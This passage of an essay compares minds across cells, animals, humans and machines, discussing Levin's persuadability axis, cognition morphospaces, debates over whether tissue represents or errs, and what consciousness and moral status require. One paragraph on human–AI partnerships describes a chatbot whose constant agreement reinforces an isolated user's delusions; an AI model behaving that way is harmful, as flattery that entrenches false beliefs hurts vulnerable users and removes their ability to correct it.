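Taking the best result can also make a score too high. Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions, and an examiner tests a fair coin through 50 interfaces, counting heads as yes. The coin has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight answers right with any one interface, but about a 94% chance of doing so with at least one of the 50. The examiner should therefore choose the interface in one set of trials and measure the score in another. She should also put similar effort into finding an interface for each subject, or a species could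 seem more intelligent only because researchers searched longer for an interface that suited it.

### Mapping minds in three spaces

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Levin, 2026) proposes three spaces for comparing cognition across several features instead of reducing each system to one score. They are based on the *morphospace*, which biologists use to compare the shapes of organisms. In a morphospace, each axis represents a feature, each organism is a point, and an empty region represents a combination of features that nobody has found.

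| Space | Axes | Systems it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Basal | Spatial complexity, computational complexity, developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, organs, xenobots |
| Neural | Agency, computational complexity, interactions between agents | Ant colonies, bird flocks, humans, robots |
| Human–AI | Cognitive complexity of the AI, human feedback control, depth of exchange | Chatbots, companion robots, brain–computer interfaces |

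The basal space is mainly for systems without neurons, from single cells to whole organs and the immune system. It includes engineered tissue such as *xenobots*, small moving constructs that researchers build from frog cells. For comparison, it includes neurons on a chip and a simple worm with a nervous system.

In the neural space, ant colonies consist of simple individuals that interact a great deal. Honeybee colonies are in the middle of the agency axis because individual bees learn and remember more, and humans are near the high end. Most artificial systems have high computational complexity but low agency, although swarms of robots interact about as much as some animal groups.

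The human–AI space is for partnerships rather than individuals. Solé and colleagues distinguish three classes. In *instrumental* partnerships, a person directs a limited tool, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. In *co-operative* ones, the AI can do complex work of its own, as when someone uses a language model as a collaborator. In *integrated* ones, both partners share in perception and decisions. An integrated partnership can go wrong if the person loses the ability to correct it. For instance, a chatbot's constant agreement may reinforce the delusions of someone who is isolated and very attached to it. Solé and colleagues call such a pair a *humanbot*.

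Solé and colleagues describe the axes of this last space in two ways. Their main text uses human feedback control, as in the table, but the caption of their diagram uses human cognitive complexity. They stress that a humanbot can form even when the person is highly capable. A healthy partnership and a humanbot are at different points when feedback control is an axis, but they could be at the same point if human cognitive complexity replaces it. The diagram would then not show the distinction that most concerns Solé and colleagues.

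They also offer a formula for agency, which measures how much a system's expected future *viability* depends on how it chooses actions. Viability is the system's distance from breaking down for good. A bacterium that stops looking for food will starve, while a chess program that plays badly can start again undamaged.

Using this formula to place systems on the axis would give odd results. A lion would have much less agency in a zoo, where it is fed anyway, than in the wild, where it dies if it hunts badly, although it might be just as good at making decisions in both places. A fragile robot on a cliff path would have a lot of agency, because one wrong step could destroy it. The formula measures how much a system's choices matter in its current surroundings, not how well it chooses.

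Another problem is deciding where a system ends. Solé and colleagues count a slime mould in a maze as a hybrid, because the experimenter's walls restrict where it can grow and so help it form a short path to food. On an open surface, it spreads irregularly. By the same reasoning, the walls that guide the load contribute to the ants' performance. An investigator has to decide whether to place the slime mould alone or with its maze, and the two could have different positions.

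### What do the empty regions mean?

All three spaces have clusters of systems separated by large gaps. Solé and colleagues attribute the gaps to the accidents of evolution, physical limits and the limits of current engineering. They do not think the empty parts of the basal space represent impossible minds. Evolution has tried only some workable designs, and researchers tend to build and study familiar kinds of systems. They see the gaps partly as opportunities for engineers, especially those who combine living tissue with artificial surroundings.

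In the human–AI space, the region of high complexity and rich conversation was largely empty until language models appeared. The gap existed because engineers had not yet built systems that fit there, and treating it as a law about minds would have been a mistake.

The size of a gap means very little, however, because Solé and colleagues placed the systems relative to one another and state that the spaces are not metric. Like the axis of persuadability, each axis therefore gives an order without distances. Someone could redraw the agency axis with a small gap between the artificial systems and the animals instead of a large one, and keep everything in the same order. This would not affect a claim about order, such as a claim that every known robot ranks below every known mammal in agency.

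Some gaps may also come from the choice of examples. A diagram with only ants and humans would have an empty region between them, which monkeys, rats and lizards would fill. To show that a gap is real, researchers would need to choose systems by a rule, before knowing where they will fall on the diagram. They would also need several people to place the systems independently, to see how far their judgements agree.

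### Choosing weights

With several dimensions, we can describe how systems differ without deciding which is best. But people sometimes need an overall ranking, for instance to choose which system to use or study. The scores in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| System | Finding a route | Recovering from injury | Equal weights | Route counts for 80% | Recovery counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
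| Delivery robot | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Rat | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Flatworm | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |

Each system beats each of the others on one capacity and loses on the other, so none ranks first on the scores alone. The rat ranks first if both capacities have equal weight, the robot if finding a route counts for most, and the flatworm if recovery counts for most. None of these weightings is wrong, since a courier company and a laboratory that studies regeneration would reasonably choose different ones.

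Weights are unnecessary when one system leads on every dimension, as a human does over a bacterium in the cognitive light cone. Such cases become rarer as the number of capacities grows. If the capacities are unrelated, the chance that one of two systems leads on all of them is one in two with two capacities and one in 512 with ten. Weights matter less if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The correlation of 0.53 between MacLean and colleagues' two tasks suggests that this is partly true of mammals and birds, though the tasks were fairly similar.

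Weights cannot help if the scores only show an order. Suppose the rat's score for recovery is 3 instead of 6. The rat is still between the robot and the flatworm, so a diagram that shows only order would look the same. But with equal weights, the rat's average falls to 4.5 and it drops from first place to last. Anyone who wanted an overall ranking from Solé and colleagues' spaces would therefore have to measure the distances along each axis before choosing weights.

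Universal intelligence also depends on a choice of weights. Its formula is a weighted sum over infinitely many environments, with simpler environments given more weight. This is more principled than picking weights to favour a particular species, but someone still has to choose the reference machine used to measure simplicity, and there is no obvious reason why simple environments should matter most to a flatworm. Scoring a shared maze test also involves weights, since counting attempts rather than minutes gives speed a weight of zero.

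### What does the axis of persuadability summarise?

TAME also denies that cognition is a single parameter, so its axis of persuadability must summarise something narrower than cognition as a whole, most plausibly the capacities that each tool relies on. Changing a setpoint relies on feedback, training relies on learning from consequences, and argument relies on language and reasoning. If training works on an animal, we know that it can learn, but not how quickly, or whether it is also good at finding its way or healing.

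The shared tests show differences in performance that Levin's axis leaves out. All 36 species in MacLean and colleagues' study learned to find food in the preliminary trials, so they all belong at the animal waypoint, but some did far better than others in later tests. The people in the maze all belong at the human waypoint, yet their rate of success in under 13 attempts ranged from about 17% to 75%, depending on whether they worked alone, in silence or with discussion. Dreyer and colleagues did not need to train the ants, because the smell of food and the position of the nest were enough to make them pull. Larger groups of ants did better because of how they coordinated, which the axis does not measure.

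## Does a place on these scales show that a system has a mind or moral status?

If training works on a cell, the cell can learn in the sense that behavioural scientists test for. We need separate arguments to conclude that it thinks, that it feels something, and that harming it would be wrong, because a system could meet the standard for one of these conclusions and not for the next.

### Can tissue get things wrong?

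The philosopher Fred Adams denies that cells and plants think at all. Ortin notes in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition* that Adams has likened plants to garage doors. An automatic door opens when its sensor detects a car, but nobody supposes it thinks about the car. Chis-Ciure and Levin, who go on to answer Adams, report that he accuses researchers of stretching words such as "learning" and "memory" until they no longer describe real cognition.

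For Adams, real cognition requires internal states that represent things. These states must be capable of being false, and they must present their object in a particular way. For example, Anna might admire the anonymous author of a newspaper column and dislike her neighbour, without knowing that they are the same man. Her thoughts present him in two ways, as the columnist and as her neighbour, which is why she can hold both attitudes toward him.

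Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that growing tissue meets all of these conditions in a simple form. They argue that the voltage pattern in a cryptic flatworm represents a two-headed body that does not yet exist. Tissue can also misread signals and build the wrong structure, much as ant colonies can fall for visual illusions. On the condition about aspects, they point out that voltage patterns are arbitrary signs, since a pattern leads to an organ only because cells respond to it in a certain way.

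The last reply misses the point. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S by convention but do not present S under one aspect rather than another. An experimenter could test whether an animal represents things under aspects by letting it learn about a feeding site separately by smell and by a landmark. The animal might then avoid the smell but approach the landmark until it discovered that both belonged to the same place. Nobody has described a comparable test for tissue.

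The reply about error is better, but a stored target isn't the kind of thing that can be false. If Tom's shopping list says "eggs" and he comes home without any, the list isn't false. The two-headed pattern in a one-headed worm likewise specifies what to build, not what is there. A thermostat's temperature reading is a better candidate, since someone who holds a match under the sensor can make the heating go off in a cold room. But if this counts as misrepresentation, even a thermostat meets the condition that was supposed to exclude simple systems.

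It is hard to say when a simple organism is wrong. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* describes bacteria that contain tiny magnets and die in the presence of oxygen. The magnets steer them towards deep, oxygen-free water, which lies in the direction of magnetic north in the northern hemisphere and magnetic south in the southern. If someone moved a southern bacterium to the northern hemisphere, its magnet would steer it towards oxygen and it would die. The bacterium is mistaken if its magnet represents the direction of safe water, but not if it represents only the direction of a magnetic pole. It swims the same way in either case, so its behaviour doesn't show which is true. Adams needs some other way to settle what a state represents, and so do Chis-Ciure and Levin if they want to say that tissue makes errors.

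### Similar abilities and shared ancestry

Even if two systems both count as cognitive, they may not have the same ability. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, Figdor (2022) asks what would make an ability in one species the same as an ability in another. Biologists use the word *character* for a trait that descent preserves across species, even if its form and use change. A human canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk express the same character, although they look different and do different jobs. The eyes of flies and mammals are not the same character, because they do not descend from a common ancestral eye, even though a shared gene, Pax-6, helps build both.

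Figdor objects to a "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions". One definition in basal cognition, for example, treats decision-making as combining information from several sources and acting on it, which almost any organism does. But abilities evolve along with the bodies that carry them out, and the change from single cells to many-celled bodies transformed behaviour. Figdor finds it implausible that the basic cognitive abilities stayed the same through such changes, and wants evidence for any claim that they did.

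She adds that she is not arguing against basal cognition and does not want to make humans the standard. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?* (2023), she criticises researchers for still judging other species by their similarity to us. The description of her 2026 project, *Biological Modality and the Mind/Body Problem*, questions the claim that cognition requires a brain or neurons, because biology is full of exceptions to such rules and this one would exclude artificial devices prematurely.

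How much Figdor's objection damages TAME depends on what TAME claims. Aerodynamics applies to bats, bees and gliders, although they did not inherit their wings from a common ancestor. Similarly, someone can say that training works on both a dog and a robot without claiming that they are related. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer her along these lines. They treat each mental description as a claim that certain behavioural tools will work, so experiments constrain it even if ancestry does not.

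Levin and Resnik appeal to ancestry to explain why we should expect cognition in tissue without a brain. They note that ion channels, electrical synapses and neurotransmitters are all older than brains, and that bacteria in biofilms use such mechanisms for brain-like signalling. The gene Pax-6 shows the weakness in this argument, because a shared component does not make the things built from it the same. Ancient ion channels make cognition in such tissue less surprising, but they don't show that it is there.

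### The missing mark of the cognitive

A definition of cognition would settle much of this question. Philosophers have looked for a *mark of the cognitive*, a set of conditions that every cognitive process meets and nothing else does. Facchin (2023) argues in *Why can’t we say what cognition is* that nobody can currently supply one.

Everyday intuition is a poor basis for deciding which systems have minds because people's intuitions differ. Facchin cites a comparison in which Italian and Japanese high-school students differed in the mental properties they attributed to androids, and a survey in which 44% of Swiss people considered robots genuinely intelligent and 56% did not. Intuition can also group different things together, as when people took jade for one mineral when it is two.

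Science does no better so far, because cognitive science is split into rival traditions. Some define cognition as computation over symbols, while others see it as the activity of a self-organising system that may extend beyond the brain. Some insist on internal representations, which others reject. These definitions contradict one another, so no one can simply combine them, and the traditions also disagree about which findings count as evidence. Even within one tradition, active inference, two groups came to opposite conclusions about whether all living things have cognition.

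If Facchin is right, Adams's conditions are one proposal among several and can't by themselves rule out that cells are cognitive. But no one can show that cells are cognitive just by choosing a definition that includes them, either. Levin and Resnik try to avoid the problem by listing more than twenty characteristics, from persistence to morality, and saying that intelligent systems have some of them. Facchin points out that such a cluster always leaves a grey area, so for many systems there may be no definite answer to whether they are cognitive. Narrower questions still have definite answers. For example, researchers can find out whether a cell's response depends on the pairing of two stimuli without first agreeing on what cognition is.

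### Are mental terms true or only useful?

Levin and Resnik's main defence is to treat "this tissue remembers" as a hypothesis that tools for studying memory will work on the tissue. Success in prediction, control and discovery, rather than a definition, then justifies the description. Discovery matters most to them, because people can make almost any framework fit known results by adding complications. They also reject the objection that a cell merely follows the rules of chemistry, since the same is true of a human brain. But they don't accept complexity or unpredictability as signs of intelligence. An investigator has to disturb the system and show what it can do.

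A false theory can still succeed, however. Navigators can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. In 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot reasoned from the false theory that heat is a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed, and discovered that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the two temperatures between which it works. Engineers still rely on this discovery.

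A description's success is better evidence for it when a rival description would have failed. Suppose someone thinks a flatworm's voltage pattern is equally likely to be a stored target or a simple switch. If an experiment's result had a 90% chance under both accounts, the odds stay even. If it had a 90% chance under the target account but only a 10% chance under the switch account, the odds become nine to one in favour of the target. Two-headed worms keep regrowing two heads, but both accounts predict this, so it doesn't help decide between them.

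To judge a record of discoveries, we also need something to compare it with. Five successes from ideas borrowed from psychology would be much more impressive if researchers had tried six such ideas than if they had tried 500. We would also have to know how often ideas from molecular biology succeed on similar problems. Levin and Resnik themselves say that it takes decades to see how fruitful a framework is.

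Some philosophers focus on whether it is useful to study plants as cognitive systems. Colaço (2022), in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren’t cognitive*, defends the research whether or not plants are cognitive. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, likewise gives more weight to what a cognitive perspective contributes to research than to whether plants are cognitive.

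Levin and Resnik could answer that for a mental description to be true is just for it to succeed. If "the worm remembers" means only that the tools for studying memory work on the worm, then their success makes the statement true. But the statement would not then imply the other things people usually mean by remembering, such as having an experience of the past. If the phrase keeps its ordinary meaning, it does imply those things, but the tools' success is only evidence that it is true. Adams objects to changing the word's meaning partway through an argument, by proving the statement in the narrow sense and then drawing conclusions from the ordinary one.

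Levin and Resnik are often careful about this. They say, for example, that cells do not have goals in the way people do. But they also say that if a behavioural approach to a tissue proves fruitful, scientists must accept the tissue as a genuine subject for the science of "a spectrum of minds". Readers could easily take "minds" in the ordinary sense.

### Morgan's Canon and a dog at a gate

Scientists who dislike such language often cite Morgan's Canon, the rule against crediting an animal with a higher capacity when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave the example of his terrier, Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony push his head between the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch, and the dog took weeks to start going straight to the right spot. A visitor who saw only the finished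 trick might have thought that Tony understood the latch. Morgan later added that the rule does not apply when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher capacity.

Levin and Resnik reject the rule's default of favoring lower explanations and would use experiments to choose between explanations. A lower explanation is also not always simpler. For example, the goal of Dennett's chess computer is much easier to describe than its circuits.

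Another argument against the rule is based on shared ancestry. Figdor cites the primatologists Frans de Waal and Pier Francesco Ferrari, who suggest that when closely related species solve similar problems in similar ways, they probably use similar mechanisms. If a chimpanzee and a human both comfort a companion who has lost a fight, explaining their behavior differently means assuming an extra evolutionary change. The argument is weaker for more distantly related species, and it doesn't apply to robots.

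Morgan's rule is useful because it requires a test that could distinguish the explanations, such as watching how Tony learned. It misleads people when they use it to decide what to believe before anyone has done such a test. If trial and error and understanding both fit the evidence, nobody yet knows which is correct, even though trial and error is the lower explanation.

### Must an agent make itself?

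The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks that comparisons like Levin's leave out what is distinctive about life. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), he argues that organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore have goals of their own, while an algorithm gets its goals from someone else. He adds that engineers separate software from hardware, which no one can do with a cell, and that organisms live in a world where most problems are not clearly defined. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he says that organisms make up their own rules and machines do not.

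Jaeger has also attacked Levin's framework in a blog post, "Why TAME is lame". Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* (2024), by a writer sympathetic to Levin, says the main charge is that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Levin and Resnik say their approach does not depend on bioelectricity. A contributor to the online discussion *Where Does the Mind Start* attributes a different criticism to Jaeger, that Levin makes bold claims about the minds of cells but retreats to ordinary talk of mechanism and computation when challenged. If that paraphrase is fair, Jaeger's criticism is similar to the worry about words that change their meaning.

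Levin would reject a line drawn simply between organisms and machines. In Footnotes2Plato's *Taming the Technological Dragon, with Michael Levin* (2023), he calls for an end to sharp classifications based on origin or material. Jaeger's criterion can withstand this objection because it concerns how a system is organised. To apply it, an investigator could list a system's parts and check which ones the system makes and replaces. A bacterium makes nearly all its parts, a thermostat makes none, and the robot dog with human neurons is in between, since the neurons renew their own molecules but cannot replace a broken leg. If engineers built a robot that could make all its own parts, at least this argument of Jaeger's against it would no longer apply.

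It is less clear that a system gets its own goals by making itself. The two-headed flatworm makes its own tissue, but experimenters imposed its body plan, and the worm now rebuilds that plan after every cut. Jaeger could say that staying alive is the worm's own goal, while the second head is something that happened to it. Levin could reply that the worm maintains its second head in the same way that it keeps itself alive. The dispute is partly about which kind of agency matters. Jaeger's criterion does not predict that an algorithm will perform badly if its goal was supplied from outside, so skilled performance by such an algorithm would not refute him.

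### Learning without awareness

The papers behind these scales make no claims about consciousness. Levin and Resnik reject panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of mind, and set aside the *hard problem* of why any physical process comes with experience. They think experience emerges somewhere along the spectrum of intelligence but have no clear view of why or how. Without knowing where it emerges, nobody can tell from a system's position whether the system is conscious.

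Chis-Ciure and Levin make no claim about consciousness either, but they point out that many of the molecules, behaviours and patterns of information processing that people treat as signs of it in a brain also occur elsewhere in the body. If consciousness depends on these features, they argue, we should take seriously the possibility that other tissues have it, even though most of the body cannot tell us in words whether it has experiences.

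The human cerebellum gives some reason to doubt the "if". It contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, with plenty of ion channels and synapses. But people born without a cerebellum are clearly conscious, although they often have trouble with movement and speech. So a brain region can have a great many of these mechanisms without being necessary for a person's experience. Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the cerebellum may have experiences of its own that it cannot report. Nobody can rule this out, but nobody can rule it out for the liver either, so the possibility is not evidence that either one has experiences.

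Learning does not settle whether a system has a mind or moral status, because people can learn without noticing. In 1998 the psychologists Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at their eyes. When the tone continued until the puff, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed that it predicted the puff. When a short silence separated the two, only those who had noticed learned. Later researchers have disputed how sharp this difference is. The fact that training works is not evidence of awareness, but if the difference holds, some kinds of conditioning might be.

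### Could other materials support sentience?

Nicolas Rouleau and Levin argued in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* (2023) that *sentience*, the capacity to feel, might exist in many different materials. The idea comes from functionalism. As Figdor explains it, functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other states. Pain, for instance, might be whatever state results from damage and causes wincing. A human brain, a mollusc's brain or a silicon computer could then all be in pain if they had a state that played this role.

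Octopuses provide some support for the idea that very different bodies can carry out the same mental role. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and most of their neurons are outside the central brain, largely in the arms. If an octopus can feel pain, pain does not need a brain organised like ours. But octopuses and humans both use neurons, and silicon or skin cells would be a much bigger departure. The role is also open to interpretation. Figdor notes that one reading of "wincing" includes what molluscs and computers do, while another excludes it. She argues that, at least for evolved abilities, roles and the bodies that carry them out change together, so biology does not support the idea that any material would do.

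On an opposing view, feeling depends on being alive. Jaeger wants neuroscience to ground consciousness in principles fundamental to life, according to The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposes a related view, that feelings arise from the brain's continual regulation of a living body. If he is right, a computer could simulate every step of that regulation and still feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Functionalists reply that consciousness is more like a calculation, since a simulated calculation is a real calculation.

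Others set stricter criteria for consciousness. Resilience quotes a 2021 paper on plants by Jon Mallatt and colleagues, who hold that a conscious being must experience a mental image of what it senses, and that this requires a brain.

| View | Single cell | Plant | Computer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience depends on role | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Sentience depends on living regulation | Possible | Possible | No |
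| Sentience depends on mental images in a brain | No | No | No |

Supporters of all three views can agree about how a system responds to rewards or arguments and still disagree about whether it feels anything. So we can't use its place on the axis of persuadability to decide which view is right.

### Being reasoned with and being able to suffer

A being has *moral status* if it matters for its own sake how others treat it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that animals' moral status depends on whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Persuadability is much closer to reasoning and talking than to suffering.

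Newborn babies show that a place on these scales can be a very poor guide to whether a system has a mind or moral status. A newborn can't be reasoned with and is far harder to train than a grown dog. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors doubted that they felt pain as adults do. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial with premature babies having heart surgery. All of them received nitrous oxide and a muscle-paralysing drug, and half also received the powerful painkiller fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had much larger hormonal stress responses and more complications afterwards. During the operation, none of the babies could have responded to a reward, instruction or argument, but whether they were in pain still mattered a great deal.

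Scientists have made similar mistakes about animals. Only a few decades ago, according to Scientific American, many believed that animals could not feel pain or other emotions. Only some of the evidence that has since changed minds is about learning. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch assessed crabs, octopuses and their relatives for the British government using eight criteria. One was associative learning, which is a form of trainability. Others included whether the animal has receptors for damage, whether it tends its wounds, whether painkillers change its response to injury, and whether it will put up with harm to gain something valuable. Parliament then included these animals in a new law on sentience.

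A language model may belong near the human end of the axis for many purposes, but that by itself is not evidence that it can suffer or that it can't. Whether a system can be trained doesn't settle the question either. Researchers who trained cultured neurons used unpredictable stimulation as a "punishment", but the word describes the stimulation's effect on the cells' activity, and a spam filter also changes in response to its errors.

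Being open to reasons does matter morally in other ways. Only someone who understands reasons can give informed consent, make a promise or deserve blame for breaking it. Manipulation can also wrong such a person in a particular way, because it bypasses their ability to understand reasons, which a newborn does not yet have. So persuadability can help determine what someone owes others and how others may influence them, but it cannot determine whether they have moral status.

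### What would we owe to new kinds of beings?

Levin and Resnik say that engineering minds in unfamiliar bodies makes it more urgent to ask what we owe the agents we create. They think it is no longer enough to compare lab-grown tissue with a human brain, or to assume that a construct without eyes or limbs has no body in any sense that matters. Such a construct might pursue goals in its own chemistry, where we would not notice them. They want ethics and law to stop relying on a division between humans and machines, since cyborgs and hybrids will not fit it. They also hope that AI could one day translate between very different kinds of minds.

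Levin connects the axis directly with ethics. Footnotes2Plato reports his view that words like "machine" should indicate what kind of relationship to have with a system, ethically as well as practically, and that misclassifying a system could cause serious moral lapses. The same writer is uneasy that Levin moves between the ethics of relationships and an engineer's wish to make interactions as efficient as possible. That unease is reasonable, because a painful shock might be the most efficient way to change an animal's behaviour, and its efficiency would improve its score on a measure of prediction and control gained for the effort.

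These proposals mostly identify shortcuts to avoid. They don't provide a way to find out whether a new being can suffer, and the existing tests don't transfer easily. One of Birch's criteria requires brain regions that combine information from different sources, and another requires nerve pathways that link the animal's damage receptors to those regions. A xenobot would fail both because it has no brain. The cognitive light cone wouldn't show whether a being can suffer either. Levin links a wider cone with wider compassion, but that is about what a being cares about, and a newborn who cares about nothing beyond the next feed can still be in pain.

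For now, people who make such beings have to act without knowing whether they can suffer. Consider a laboratory that keeps 10,000 xenobots, whose researchers see a 1% chance that xenobots can suffer. Because the xenobots are all of one kind, either all of them can suffer or, much more likely, none can. The expected number of sufferers, 100, is therefore misleading. The small chance that all 10,000 can suffer is a good reason to take easy precautions, such as making no more xenobots than an experiment needs, but a weaker reason to abandon research that might help people regrow damaged organs, since those patients can certainly suffer.
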